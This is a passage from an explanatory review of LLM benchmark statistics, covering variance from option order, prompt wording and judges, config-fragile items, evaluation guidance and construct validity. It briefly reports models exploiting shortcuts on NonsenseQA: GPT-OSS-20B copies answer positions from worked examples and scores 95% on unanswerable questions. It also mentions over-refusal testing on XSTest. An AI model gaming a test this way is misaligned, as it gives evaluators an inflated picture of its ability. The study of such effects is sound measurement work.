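Generalized accuracy is the average of $p_{mi}$ over the whole curve, and it can be well below the model's chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly. With $\theta_m = 2$ and $\tau = 2$, that chance is 88%, but generalized accuracy is about 78%, because hard items lower the average more than easy items raise it.

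Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading models to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave much the same accuracies as simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The usual formula gave the widest intervals, and averaging several trials per item fell in between. Some of the mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions, such as that difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data, but care is still needed because Zhou and colleagues had trouble with a similar fit.

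The difficulty estimates are also useful for comparing groups of questions. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had a median estimated difficulty close to zero. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels are wrong even for people.

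A mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. Their performance varied more between table questions than between logic questions, but they were more consistent when answering the same table question repeatedly. These two results go together because when a model averages 83%, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is always $0.83\times0.17=0.141$, so more variance between questions leaves less within them.

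The split shows where extra trials would help. In an invented example, the table and logic tasks each have 100 questions, and the within-question variance is 0.02 for tables and 0.06 for logic. With one trial per question, both scores have a margin of 7.4 points. Unlimited trials would reduce it to 6.8 points for tables and 5.6 for logic.

When the trials are different orderings, the within-question part measures sensitivity to order plus any noise between repeated runs. The simple equation treats all trials of a question as interchangeable, which is reasonable for randomly drawn orders. An evaluator who uses cyclic rotations needs another term for the position of the correct answer.

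### Errors that every item shares

A test run under one prompt wording gives little information about how the score would change under another. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing of New York University splits the variation in a score into parts due to items, prompt wording, judges (the language models that mark free-form answers), temperature, and the interactions between these factors. An interaction is an effect specific to one combination, such as a judge being unusually strict about one item.

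Messing treats items and wordings as random draws from larger populations, and models, like temperature, as fixed choices. Leaving out the temperature terms, the variance of a score averaged over $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording×judge}}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NVM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVMR}.$$

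The terms for wording, judge, and the interaction between them do not contain $N$. A lenient judge shifts the score on every item, as does an option order shared by the whole test, so adding items does not average out either effect.

The interval from the usual formula keeps shrinking all the same, so it contains the target less and less often. Suppose a model's accuracy is 72% on average over all reasonable wordings, and the choice of wording shifts it with a standard deviation of one point. If the evaluator uses one wording and one answer per item, the results are:

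| Items | Margin from the usual formula | Correct margin | How often the usual 95% interval contains 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 84% |
| 20,000 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 45% |
| 200,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 16% |

In Messing's simulation, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval fell from 42% to 7% as items were added. If the errors were normally distributed, the interval was about 3.5 times too narrow at the start and 22 times too narrow at the end. For coverage to fall that far, the number of items would have to grow roughly fortyfold while the shared error stayed the same.

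At the 42% starting point, the simulated shared error was already large compared with the error from items. This is consistent with tests in which models grade other models. Messing had three judges rate 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under several wordings. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average, judges' disagreements about particular items 16.7%, and interactions between judge and wording 12.4%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5% or so, at 120 times the original cost.

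Correcting the interval requires estimating the variation it leaves out, and estimates from only a few wordings or judges are poor. With three wordings, Messing's corrected intervals covered the target 80% to 90% of the time. A bootstrap that simulates new data from the fitted model restored coverage to the full 95%. When the target was the average over one fixed panel of judges, the corrected intervals were too wide and covered it 99% to 100% of the time. This is the same difference as between benchmark and generalized accuracy, with judges in place of items.

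### Orders or items on a fixed budget

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU need no judge. In the April 2026 version of the same paper, items account for 43.4% of the variance on MMLU and prompt wording for 0.5%. In a task where judges chose the better of two replies, the order of the replies also accounted for 0.5%.

Wording's 0.5% share can still matter on a large test. If these are shares of the variance of a single answer, and if the whole 0.5% were common to all items, wording would matter more than the choice of items on any test with more than 87 questions ($43.4/0.5$). The common part seems to be much smaller. Another version of the paper gives MMLU accuracies of 83.9% to 85.3% under four wordings, a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, some of which may come from flips on individual questions. Sampling error falls to 0.7 points at about 2,700 questions. The choice of items therefore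 matters far more for a single MMLU subject with 200 questions, but wording may matter more for all 14,000 questions.

Shared effects of option order seem similarly small. The gaps that Song and colleagues found between the best and worst of eight orders correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Spreading the variants over different items is the protection against a shared effect that takes the least compute. The table uses the variances from the 200-item example and adds a one-point wording effect. Each design has 800 calls under deterministic decoding.

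| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 200 items, one wording and order, each prompt sent four times | ± 6.5 points |
| 200 items, each in four wordings with a new order each time | ± 5.5 points |
| 800 items, one wording throughout, a random order for each item | ± 3.7 points |
| 800 items, four wordings with 200 items each, a random order for each item | ± 3.3 points |

The last design uses no more calls than the third and removes three quarters of the shared variance. So if there are enough items, the best use of the budget is still one call per item, with both wording and order assigned at random. Repeating items in several orders is worthwhile when the items run out or when the evaluator wants a flip rate.

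Messing tested similar strategies on 200 MMLU questions. One strategy sent every prompt three times, another used each question once, and the third followed the variance estimates, using all the available questions before adding wordings. Sending every prompt three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the third strategy's. Using each question once worked well until the questions ran out. Its error then stopped falling, and at the larger budgets the third strategy's error was about half as large. Ignoring wording did little harm to the intervals here. At the two smallest budgets, the intervals from repeated prompts contained the correct value 91% and 93% of the time, compared with 7% in the simulation.

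### Items whose result depends on the settings

Messing's wordings were mild paraphrases, and the answer format and scoring method stayed the same. Parupudi varied more of the set-up and found much larger effects. Combining the six option orders with four prompt formats gave 24 configurations in which the model wrote its answer. In two more, the software picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability per token. Parupudi calls an item *config-fragile* for a model if the model's answer is correct in some of the 26 configurations and wrong in others.

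| Model | Standard configuration | Lowest | Highest | Correct answers lost in at least one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 80.6% |

In the first two rows, the ranking of Gemma and Llama reverses between configurations, which no interval over items would show. Gemma leads by 4.8 points in the standard configuration. With 3,679 items, the margin of error on that difference is 1.6 points even if the evaluator ignores the pairing, so the interval excludes zero. But Llama never scored below 52.0%, so it led by at least 21 points in the configuration where Gemma scored 30.6%.

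Four of the 12 models came first under some configuration, including Mixtral, which was eleventh in the standard one. Two of the four took 24 of the 26 first places, with median leads of about 180 and 100 items. The other two came first once each, by one item and by three. The list of four winners therefore makes the ranking look more arbitrary than it was. More importantly, two different models each won by a comfortable margin, depending on the settings.

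Parupudi also compared adjacent models in the standard ranking, using only the items on which both gave stable results. Of the 11 pairs, five had identical results on those items, four differed on a single item, and two had differences that cancelled out. Fragile items accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between adjacent models. Parupudi concludes that the stable items do not support the ranking.

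This is correct, but the test was nearly certain to give this result. An item separates two models on the stable set only if one model gets it right in all 26 configurations and the other gets it wrong in all 26. For the nine pairs with at most one disagreement, at most a few hundred of the 3,679 items were stable for both models, and most of those were presumably very easy or very hard. One bad configuration can also make most items fragile. When Gemma's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 30.6%, at least 65% of the items it had answered correctly became fragile. Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally capable.

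The result matters for shortened benchmarks, whose designers often keep the roughly 100 items that best separate strong models from weak ones. In Parupudi's data, such items were fragile for 96% of models, compared with 85% for items in general. An average of 5.7 models could come first under some configuration with the 100 most discriminating items, compared with 5.1 with a random 100.

Safety test results also depend on the evaluation settings. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment-related benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the decoding, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On every benchmark, changing the settings could reverse the ranking of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings occurred. When they ran one model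 through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, its TruthfulQA score varied by 21.7 points, partly because the packages score different things.

Anyone who can choose among configurations can exploit this variation. The best of ten equally good attempts scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so if wording changes produce a standard deviation of one point, reporting the best of ten would raise the score by about 1.5 points. In a simulation based on ratings of political ideology on a scale of 1 to 5, Messing found that submitting ten variants and reporting the best inflated the score by 0.26 units. Averaging over eight wordings reduced this inflation by only 12%, while averaging over three judges with one wording reduced it by 30%.

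### What the International Network advises

Ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, belong to the group behind the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026). The document advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Several of its recommendations bear on repeated orderings:

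- Run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and measure sampling variation, with the number depending on the budget, and record that number.
- Expect outputs to vary even at temperature zero.
- Report uncertainty as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent).
- Choose the summary to fit the purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case statistic for assessing risk.
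- State how the trials of each item become one score.

Under deterministic decoding, the extra trials should use new input orders. The advice on uncertainty does not specify which kind of accuracy to estimate, so an evaluator could follow it and still publish an interval for benchmark accuracy that readers mistake for an interval for generalized accuracy. Evaluators should also report the number of orders alongside any worst-case statistic.

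The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. This prevents evaluators from choosing a wording because it happened to score well on the reported items, but the result still describes the chosen wording, not a typical one. Holding out items for tuning also widens the confidence interval, which is twice as wide with a quarter of the items. The network acknowledges that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

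Much of this guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2, which covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST released it as a draft on January 30, 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. The July guidance still linked to that draft, and the responsible NIST centre's list of publications and news showed no final version in early December 2026.

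## Whether an order-averaged score measures capability

Whether an order-averaged score measures a capability depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An evaluator can run every order and compute the right interval without establishing construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. Even so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

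### A claim about audio models

In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write that running all option orders gives "the most reliable estimate of a model's true capability". They tested six audio-language models, which accept sound as well as text, at temperature zero. The questions came from MMLU and two audio benchmarks, MMAU (933 items) and MMAR (815 items). They also used a speech synthesiser to convert the questions and options to speech.

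Researchers first moved every correct answer to option A, then to B, C and D in turn. Accuracy shifted by about 5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Qwen models, but by nearly 24 points for Phi-4-Multimodal. They then asked each audio question in all 24 orders and took the most frequent answer. This raised the score in all 24 combinations of model and audio test, by 1.5 to 8.4 points.

A vote combines the answers from 24 calls, and Lin and colleagues do not report order-averaged accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting for an unhelpful published order and how much from combining answers. Two other studies tested one of their models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on MMAU. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) reports the model's average score over all 24 orders with greedy decoding. *All That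 Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the model with the sound removed.

| Study | What the score counts | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | published order | 74.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | majority vote over 24 orders | 78.0% |
| López and colleagues | published order | 68.2% |
| López and colleagues | average over 24 orders | 68.1% |
| López and colleagues | right in all 24 orders | 49% |
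| Foo and colleagues | published order | 74.8% |
| Foo and colleagues | published order, no audio | 48.7% |

The studies used different prompts, scoring methods and selections of items, so small differences between their results mean little. But within the second study, the choice of statistic alone changes the result by 19 points, and a reader could take any of these figures as the model's capability.

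The claim is partly right, because a published order can inflate a model's score. In the second study, Kimi-Audio scored 71.1% in the published order, the highest of its 24 scores, which averaged 63.8%. One possible reason is that MMAU's correct answers are unevenly placed. Of the items that Lin and colleagues kept, 38% had the correct answer under A and only 13% under D. A model that favours A gains marks from that layout, and averaging removes them.

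The vote also changed which model came first. Gemini led Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 0.2 points on MMAU in the published order and trailed it by 2.4 after the vote. The published order may have hidden Qwen's ability, or Gemini's answers may have varied less with the order, so that it had less to gain from a vote. Telling which explanation is right would require a separate measure of the same ability, such as answers to the questions without any options. The study has no such measure and reports no confidence intervals.

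### Questions with no knowable answer

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a test on which no model should beat chance. It has 1,000 questions, each made of 5 to 20 random words. Each question has four options of one to six random words, and the one counted as correct is chosen at random. Five worked examples of the same kind come before each question.

Thirteen open-weight models took the test with the "correct" answer moved to the same position in every question and worked example. Averaged over the runs, they scored between 40% and 95%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4%, and its written reasoning explicitly referred to the answers in the examples. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.7% without mentioning them.

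Averaging over positions did not help here because the answer's position in the examples moved along with its position in the question. If the answer is under B in all the examples and in the question, a model that copies the position from the examples is right. It is right again when both move to C, so even all-orders accuracy would be high. If the examples stay fixed while the question's options rotate, the same model is right in only one of four rotations and averages 25%.

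The difference also appears on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 82.7% when the answers in the worked examples moved with the test answer and 73.7% when the examples stayed as they were. A small DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 64.2% to 44.7%. An evaluator who reorders options should therefore keep the worked examples fixed or shuffle them independently.

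Other shortcuts depend on the content of an option, which stays the same wherever the option stands:

| Shortcut on questions the model can't answer | Result after averaging over a full rotation |
|---|---|
| favouring one position or letter | chance-level marks only |
| copying the answer position from fixed examples | chance-level marks only |
| copying it when examples and question move together | full advantage remains |
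| choosing the longest or most plausible-looking option | full advantage remains |
| recognising the answer text from training data | full advantage remains |

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested for content clues by asking three models to answer 400 legal questions from the options alone. Averaging over versions with the correct option in each of the four positions changed the models' scores by at most 2.2 points. The paper concludes that reordering does not correct for answers that a model can recognise without the question.

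Option length may be one such clue. The longest option was correct on 45% of the audio items that López and colleagues examined, and three of their four models chose it 50% to 52% of the time. When other language models reworded the wrong options, usually making them longer, Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy on MMAU fell from 63.0% to as low as 27.1%. Its scores had a standard deviation of 13.7 points across seven wordings of the wrong options, whereas reordering produced a standard deviation of at most 2.7 points for any model.

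### Dashes in place of letters

Nowak and colleagues propose a different remedy that takes one call per question:

1. Put an identical dash in front of every option instead of a letter.
2. Ask the model to finish by repeating the full text of its chosen option.
3. Use a small language model that measures similarity in meaning to match that text to the nearest option.

On NonsenseQA, the method cut GPT-OSS-20B's average from 95.4% to 54.0% and brought most of the other models' averages much closer to 25%. On five real benchmarks, it reduced the variance of a model's accuracy across answer positions to 0.33 of its former value on average. It took about 3% longer than the usual method in a timing test.

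The average combines very different ratios, such as 0.11 on CommonsenseQA and 0.99 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Some of the benefit comes from undoing a problem that the experiment created by moving the examples. When the examples are not moved, the published figures for CommonsenseQA give a ratio of about 0.33. The models mostly ran with random sampling, so part of the variance is noise unrelated to position.

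Lower variance doesn't show that the new scores are closer to the truth. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B's average fell from 45.6% to 36.7%, while the other 12 models changed by less than 4 points. The worked examples stayed fixed on GPQA, so the loss of a moving pattern to copy can't explain that fall. The model may do worse when it has to repeat an option's text. Nowak and colleagues also state that their method does not try to correct position bias, and they suggest combining it with methods that do.

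### Less bias without closer agreement with people

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had the outside measure that the audio study lacked. They studied language models that mark texts against a rubric, a list of scores from 1 to 5 with a description of each. Choosing a score from the list is much like answering a multiple-choice question, so the order of the list can affect the model's choice.

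Six open-weight judges scored texts at temperature zero. For each text, the experimenters listed the five possible scores in ten balanced orders, with each score appearing in each position twice, in ten random orders, or in the usual order ten times. If position had no influence, a judge would choose each position in the balanced orders 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

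Balancing cancels these preferences in the averaged scores by design. To test whether it also improved the scores, Xu and colleagues compared them with human ratings of summaries and short stories. Balancing detectably raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.02 to 0.08, and never detectably lowered it. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to strongly biased judges. That is broadly right, but the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B also improved slightly on summaries, and Gemma-3-12B did not improve on stories even though it was clearly biased.

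Removing a bias therefore does not always make scores more valid. A judge biased toward the last option will give too many fives when the scores are listed from 1 to 5. If the bias raised every text's score by the same amount, removing it would not change the ranking of the texts or the correlation with human ratings. Removing the bias improves the correlation only if it affected some texts more than others.

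The gain also did not require exactly balanced orders. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones in 10 of the 12 combinations. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did, while repeating the usual order ten times gave 8%.

Balancing one order can leave bias from another. When a judge scored several qualities in one prompt, such as coherence and relevance, their order affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. At most, moving a quality within the list changed its average score by 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

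### Faults that every order shares

Averaging over input orderings reduces errors that differ between orderings, but it does not reduce a fault present in all of them, and the confidence interval does not show that fault.

Leaked test items are one example. A model that has seen a question during training may remember the text of the answer and pick it in any position. If it remembers only the letter, reordering the options will lower its score. A drop can therefore be a sign of leakage, but a steady score does not rule it out. Keeping the items secret is better protection. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes an American government programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with vision-language models. For the same reason, NonsenseQA provides code that generates new questions instead of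 a fixed set.

Averaging over orderings also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95% in each order and gives the same answers every time. Its order-averaged accuracy, flip rate and confidence interval would not reveal the errors.

Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to find the prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do, lowers the score in every order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that results from a badly suited prompt are little evidence of what the model could do with a better one. When Lin and colleagues removed the letters in front of the options, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fell from 70.8% to 60.8% on MMAU. Averaging over 24 orders without the letters would measure this lower performance more precisely. A confidence interval computed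 from a single prompt template also leaves out the variation between prompts.

Scoring software can also distort the score. Foo and colleagues checked 185 replies whose format made them hard to score automatically. The benchmarks' official scorers, which look for matching text, agreed with human markers on 26.0% of these replies, while a language model used as a scorer agreed on 97.2%. Many of the rejected replies were correct but wordy. Averaging over orders doesn't remove this error, because a wordy model will be wordy in every order.

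Finally, the test may measure a different skill from the one in its name. One MMAU question asks for the source of a "moo" sound, which a model can answer without hearing anything. Foo and colleagues tested eight audio-language models on three benchmarks and found that the models kept, on average, 60% to 72% of their accuracy without the audio.

Those percentages overstate the problem, because guessing alone would retain much of the score. On MMAU, average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 44.6% without sound. Chance is 25%, so the models kept about 45% of their above-chance score. On MMAR, they averaged 34.2% without sound. Foo and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, but López and colleagues put random choice at 33.0%, partly because many items have only two options. Against that baseline, the models gained very little from MMAR's text. The problem is better established for MMAU,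 where a text-only model, Gemma-3-27B, scored 48.3%. Averaging over orders can't separate points earned from the text alone from points earned by listening.

### Three views of order sensitivity

Even on a sound test, evaluators disagree about what it means when a model's answer changes with the order of the options. For example, Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options "heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical". The model chose option A in all four rotations, so it was right only once, when "heat" was option A. In the other three, it gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability and the rest to option A.

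The model's order-averaged accuracy on this item is 25%, and its all-orders accuracy is zero. A vote across the rotations ends in a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities clearly favors "heat", because each wrong option received a high probability only in the rotation that put it first.

One view treats option order as a nuisance: the model has some knowledge of radiators, which its preference for A partly hides. An option's position has nothing to do with physics, so a measure of physics knowledge should not depend on it. A single order arbitrarily helps or hurts each model, as with Kimi-Audio, and averaging over a few random orders removes most of this effect.

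Order has little effect on strong models' total scores, which supports this view. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* compared original and shuffled versions of 1,037 law-school admission questions. The scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equivalent to within two percentage points on every section. Li and colleagues found that the performance of reasoning models also varied less than that of other models when a relevant document's position in a list changed. Order may still matter for some tasks, as *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that position bias in video reasoning is smaller in the strongest models but does not disappear.

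On one view, knowing an answer includes recognising it wherever it appears among the options. A teacher would conclude that a pupil who chose "heat" only when it was listed first did not know the answer. An order-averaged score, however, gives a model credit for answers it would abandon if the options were reordered. Gupta and colleagues applied this view in their MMLU score by requiring a correct answer both before and after the options were shuffled.

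The stricter standard of requiring a correct answer in every order can change which model scores higher. On MMSU, a speech benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a higher average over the 24 orders than Audio Flamingo 3 (62.5% against 60.8%). But López and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3 was right in all 24 orders slightly more often (42% against 40%).

However, GPT-OSS-20B scored between 92% and 97% on NonsenseQA in every run, even though it had no knowledge of the answers. Stability is therefore better treated as an expected result of knowledge than as proof of it.

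**Whether the average is the right score depends on the intended use.** This view builds on the advice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to fit the statistic to the purpose. The average is the right score for a quiz app that shows the model one random order, but a service that combines answers from several orders should be judged by the score of the combined system.

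In the rubric study, Xu and colleagues ranked four competing replies or summaries for each prompt, both with the balanced orders and with the usual one. The top choice differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21% to 38%. These changes matter to a developer who uses the judge to pick the single best reply, but a researcher who only wants the average mark of hundreds of texts can largely ignore them.

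This third view is the most useful for choosing a statistic, but it doesn't establish construct validity. A score suits a purpose only if the test resembles that purpose, and people who ask a chatbot a question rarely give it four answers to choose from. The publisher of a general benchmark also can't know how every reader will use the score.

### The case for a separate reliability figure

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests reporting reliability alongside accuracy to serve readers with different purposes. The comment responds to NIST's request for views on its draft guidance for automated benchmarks. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all working as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

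They divide reliability into four parts, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result
- robustness: whether performance holds up when the wording, data format or environment changes
- predictability: whether the model can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety: how serious its failures are

Their main argument is that a single accuracy figure can't distinguish a model that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that fails a different 30% on each run. Users of the first can learn to avoid those tasks or fix the cause, while users of the second never know which results to trust. They also argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone.

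They also found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They therefore want multiple runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The argument also applies to option order, since a flip rate measures robustness, but the evidence applies less well because the experiments varied instructions, data formats and technical faults in agent tasks, not the order of multiple-choice options. The comment also describes the four parts as independent of capability. That can't be strictly true of answer flips, because Ok and colleagues derived a limit on the flip rate from accuracy.

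A reliability figure also depends on a sound test. The Princeton University researchers found that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. When the researchers limited the analysis to verified tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.
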